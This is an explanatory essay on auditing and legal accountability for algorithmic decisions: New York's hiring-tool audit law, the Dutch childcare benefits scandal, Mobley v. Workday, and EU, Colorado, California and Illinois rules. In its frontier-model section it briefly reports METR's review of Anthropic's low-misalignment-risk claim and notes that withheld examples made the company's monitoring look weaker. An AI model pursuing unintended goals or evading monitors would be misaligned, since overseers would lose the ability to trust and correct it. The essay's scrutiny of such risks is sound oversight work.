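If Local Law 144 was meant to reduce discrimination, there is a strong case that it failed, because nobody can tell whether it has. Researchers don't know how many employers use covered tools, and they found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, so they can't follow most tools over time. The audits also don't show how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants. Amsterdam made that comparison for its welfare model and learned that its caseworkers were biased too. Without such a comparison, an applicant who reads an impact ratio of 0.75 can't tell whether a human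 would be fairer.

Wright and colleagues criticise the law but think it has achieved some first steps. It has made some employers measure their results and ask whether they need the software. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That shows the law can change behaviour, though the change may not have helped applicants if the recruiters who replaced the software were more biased.

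Many of the flaws are in the department's rules, which it could rewrite without a new law. The rules define when a tool "substantially assists" a decision, set the median as the test for scores, and allow the 2% exclusion and unregulated test data. Wright and colleagues would cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would limit audit data to the previous 12 months and to hiring relevant to New York. They would also have regulators rerun a small random sample of audited systems to check that companies had supplied honest data.

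The companies that build the software would be harder to regulate. Most employers rent their tools, and the vendor holds the training data and the model that an auditor would want to examine. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere.

The council could also set a minimum impact ratio, which would stop employers from continuing to use a tool after publishing a bad result. But on its own, this might make employers less honest about their audits. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 already has a reason not to disclose it, and the risk of losing the tool would add another. A minimum would also require the city to treat a fixed gap in selection rates as unfair in every job, even though the same ratio can come from a biased tool or from a real difference in applicants' experience.

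A more useful change, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would be to make employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool. Officials could then compare the register with vendors' customer lists, and employers would have to explain any gaps without an applicant having to notice them first. The city would also have to narrow the loopholes in the definition of which tools the law covers, or employers could say that theirs didn't count.

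## Who must submit to an audit, and who answers for a wrong decision?

Even if every employer in New York registered its audit with the city, a rejected applicant would learn only how a tool treats groups. The applicant wouldn't know why the tool rejected them, whether it processed their work history correctly, or whom to ask for a review.

To hold anyone accountable for a wrong decision, the person affected needs to be told that software played a part in it and what counted against them. They also need a way to contest the result before someone who can change it. An organisation has to take responsibility, without being able to blame its supplier, and provide a remedy such as back pay or a new assessment. Each of these is worth much less without the others. For example, a right of appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know what an official thinks they did wrong.

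### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare, from a third for families with high incomes to as much as 96% for poor ones. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so families may have to pay some of it back. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authorities, who run the scheme, began using a "risk classification model" in 2013 to find applications likely to contain errors.

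The developers built the model by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. It gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who received no explanation of the score. Payments to the selected families stopped immediately.

One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The government told Amnesty that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty replied that the model still scored people partly on whether they were Dutch, which is hard to dispute.

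Much of the harm came from the rules that officials applied next. If a parent had forgotten a signature or paid their own share late, the authorities could reclaim all the money the family had received. If they labelled a parent a fraudster and wanted back more than €3,000, they assumed without checking that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay in instalments. The tax authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of fraud detection, so they had a reason to pursue people whether or not the accusations were true.

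Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The civil servants could not have explained the scores. Families lost their homes, and some parents lost their jobs or divorced. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble, but the scandal became public only in 2018. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

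Amnesty itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. An audit could have found that the model used citizenship as a factor, and probably that it gave non-Dutch parents higher scores. But even with an unbiased model, officials would have applied the same rules and ruined families, though the harm would have been spread more evenly across nationalities.

The government has spent years trying to compensate the families affected. By the end of 2025, officials had assessed more than 69,000 applications, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter sent to the lower house of parliament in February. Each parent they recognised as a victim received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400. These figures cover the whole scandal, including families the model never selected.

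Some parents have had to appeal decisions made by the compensation scheme itself. The Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, published figures showing that officials turned down 14,805 parents at a quick first check and then recognised them after a full assessment, a number equal to about a fifth of all applications. Another 92 parents won recognition only by objecting to the full assessment.

Some errors may also have favoured parents. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. A second letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) of 3 July, called the report incorrect and incomplete. The government said its mailing records could show that it had sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent had replied, and it refused to reopen the cases. It would be much easier to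 tell who was right if officials had recorded their reasons at the time.

By June 2026, more than 20,000 parents had applied for further damages, and the government expected about 26,000 to apply in total. It hopes to finish paying them by the end of 2027. It thought this would have taken at least another ten to twenty years under its previous procedure.

### Can the company that built the software be liable?

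In the United States, employers are responsible for discrimination in hiring whether or not they use software. The law recognises two main kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact means using an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Applicants don't have to prove intent in a disparate-impact case, so this is the more natural claim against a screening tool.

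It is less clear whether the software's maker is liable too. The leading case is against Workday, which rents recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has depression and anxiety, sued the company in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been rejected every time.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin threw out the claims of intentional discrimination and the argument that Workday was an employment agency in July 2024. But she let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that employers had handed part of their hiring to it.

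Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday* explains how Lin distinguished agents from other software vendors. The maker of a spreadsheet or email program isn't an agent, because employers delegate no responsibility to it. Workday's tools allegedly reject some candidates and recommend others, work that recruiters used to do. Lin also worried about a gap in the law. If a vendor secretly designed a tool to screen out Black applicants, the employers using it would not have intended to discriminate, and the vendor could say it hadn't hired anyone.

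Mobley's evidence at that stage was thin but suggestive. Some rejections came outside business hours and within an hour of an application. The number of rejections is harder to interpret, because many people apply for jobs through Workday and some would have records like Mobley's even if the software were fair. If each application had an independent 5% chance of success, about one applicant in 170 would get 100 rejections in a row. With a 2% chance, about one in eight would. A judge can let a lawsuit proceed on this evidence, but proving disparate impact will require data on many applicants.

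Mobley can now seek it. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin allowed him to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday objected that it doesn't recommend candidates, but Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match tool, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday also suggested that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that if there had been widespread discrimination, its scale was no reason to leave the victims uninformed.

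The Clearinghouse reports that the court later required Workday to identify the customers using HiredScore, another set of its AI features. New York's officials have never had a list like that. A lawsuit can therefore uncover information that a disclosure law missed, though this one took more than two years to do so. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from Mobley's lawyers.

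Workday has also challenged the age claim, arguing, HR Dive reports, that the federal age discrimination law protects employees from disparate impact but not job applicants. Two federal appeal courts, for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have taken that view. Lin allowed the claim anyway, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal before the case was over. A higher court could still throw out the age claim.

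Other claims don't depend on that question. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that a June ruling let applicants from outside California sue under the state's law, because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Lin also allowed a claim that the software can pick up signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, to proceed. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it.

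Workday says that the claims are false, that its tools consider only qualifications, and that it rigorously tests them for harm to protected groups. When Law360 reported the July decision, the latest it lists, no court had ruled on whether the tools discriminate. So far, the case has established only that a vendor may have to defend itself against such claims.

Employers also remain exposed to liability. In *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Duane Morris lawyers advise them to find out how their tools rank candidates, check the results for disparate impact, and negotiate audit rights with vendors. An employer with no right to examine the tool may have to defend decisions it can't explain.

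The federal government has meanwhile stepped back from enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley in 2024, citing AI guidance that it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The order doesn't stop private lawsuits, but few applicants can afford one or know that software rejected them.

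### Is passing a fairness test a defence?

An employer can't defeat a discrimination claim just by showing that its tool met one fairness criterion. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex, applicants must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then justify the practice by proving it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicants can win if the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

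The law therefore deals with the conflict between fairness criteria by considering them in turn. A court usually begins with selection rates, the subject of demographic parity. It then considers whether the tool predicts good work, which is closer to the concerns behind calibration. The employer has to justify the gap that remains, but it doesn't have to equalise everything. The question about alternatives could be the most dangerous one for developers. Obermeyer and colleagues showed how much a different target variable can reduce a disparity in a health-care algorithm, and an applicant's expert could look for a similar change in a hiring model.

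In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court reviewed a written test that Connecticut used to decide which employees it would consider for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The court held that this result did not excuse the test, because the law protects individuals, including the Black candidates who had failed. Similarly, an employer today could hire equal shares of men and women and still have to defend software that screened out more women at an earlier stage.

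Testing for bias still helps an employer in court. Under California employment regulations that took effect in October 2025, courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. An employer that found a disparity and ignored it could therefore hurt its own case.

The defence is easier to establish in age cases, where an employer can rely on a reasonable factor other than age. Mobley's collective could therefore prove that the software disadvantaged older people and still lose.

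### What Europe and Colorado require

Discrimination suits usually begin after someone has been harmed. The EU's AI Act is meant to catch problems earlier. It classes systems as high-risk if they are used for purposes such as choosing job applicants, deciding who is entitled to public benefits, or scoring people's creditworthiness. Providers, the companies or public bodies that develop such systems, must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records, and make human oversight possible. The Act doesn't specify which fairness criterion they must use or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

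For most of these uses, providers assess their own systems. They check each system against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration that it complies, and put it on the market. The main exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where providers can choose to assess their own systems only if they have fully applied recognised technical standards. Otherwise, an approved outside body must be involved. AI built into products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often involve an outside body. National authorities can investigate any of these systems later.

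Under the Act, a model like the Dutch one would count as high-risk because it helps decide who keeps a public benefit, but the tax authorities could build and certify it themselves. Parents would have more rights than they had in 2013, because they could ask for an explanation of the model's part in a decision that significantly affected them. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies, so a government could exempt the kind of office that caused the scandal from fines.

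The high-risk rules were supposed to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards weren't ready. The EU postponed the rules for hiring, benefits, credit and similar uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

Colorado has changed course more sharply. Its 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of their systems every year. The legislature postponed that law and then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which drops both duties. From 1 January 2027, organisations must tell people when they use software that materially influences important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain it and the software's role. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider.

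| | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Colorado, SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the system before use | Usually the provider; an outside body for some biometric systems and many regulated products | Nobody has to |
| Standard | Requirements on risk, data, records, accuracy and human oversight | Notice, explanation, correction of data and human review |
| Required fairness threshold | None | None |
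| Who enforces it | National authorities | The state attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | Generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $20,000 per violation |

Colorado's version would have been more useful to a Dutch parent who wanted to know what was wrong with an application. But it relies on individuals to notice problems, and one person can't see that a tool rejects twice as many women as men. Human review may also change little, as at the hospital where doctors corrected few of the health-care algorithm's mistakes. A good law would combine Colorado's explanations with tests that compare results across groups, preferably run by someone other than the developer.

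### California regulates auditors

Governor Newsom of California signed two laws on outside assessment of AI on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models and systems.

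As StateScoop describes them, neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 makes a company submit to an audit. AB 1405 regulates auditors, and SB 813 provides for organisations that companies could turn to. New York makes employers get their hiring tools audited but doesn't approve the auditors. California's register could stop an employer from hiring a friendly consultant with no standards to meet, but only if the employer has another reason to hire an auditor.

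### Audits of frontier models are a separate matter

Some new rules require outside audits of the most advanced general-purpose models, but these audits address the possibility of catastrophic harm. A job applicant wouldn't learn from them whether a screening tool was fair.

Illinois passed the first state law of this kind, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. Federal commitments are voluntary and fall under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors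 may start work before they have standards to check against.

An outside reviewer can find weaknesses in a company's argument even while agreeing with its conclusion. In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, so the conclusion might not hold for a more capable model. It disagreed with much of Anthropic's case and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

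### Cost, trade secrets and too few auditors

Companies object that compulsory audits are expensive, especially for small firms. They are, but an audit can cost much less than a mistake. Amsterdam paid Deloitte €35,000 in connection with its welfare model, less than the Dutch government has paid the average recognised victim of the childcare scandal. Even an inexpensive audit is a waste of money, however, if it examines the wrong things. For small employers, the vendor could pay for the main tests and share the findings, as long as each employer with enough applicants also checked its own results. Legislators could also limit full audits to decisions about matters such as income, liberty or health.

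Developers also worry that audits will expose trade secrets. But the developer can keep the model, as in the government's face-recognition tests, and a court can order the parties to keep evidence confidential. People affected by a decision need to see even less. An applicant who learns that the software misread a two-year gap in their CV can dispute the error without seeing any code. Welfare offices have a better argument for secrecy, because some applicants could use a list of risk factors to avoid detection. That may justify keeping the full list private, but it doesn't justify refusing to tell a parent which document is missing.

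Secrecy can still mislead the public when an auditor sees the withheld evidence. METR said that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers would have had no reason to suspect this if METR had not been allowed to say so.

The shortage of qualified auditors is the hardest problem to solve quickly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A register like California's can help keep out bad auditors, but qualified ones still have to be trained. If a law suddenly required thousands of audits, many companies would probably be certified after a rushed review.

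This is a better reason to phase in audits than to do without them. The shortage is also likely to be worse for frontier models, where experts disagree about what to test, than for hiring or welfare tools. For those tools, a competent statistician can compare error rates between groups if reliable records exist and the law gives them access. Governments could start with their own systems, where they control the records and don't need a company's permission.
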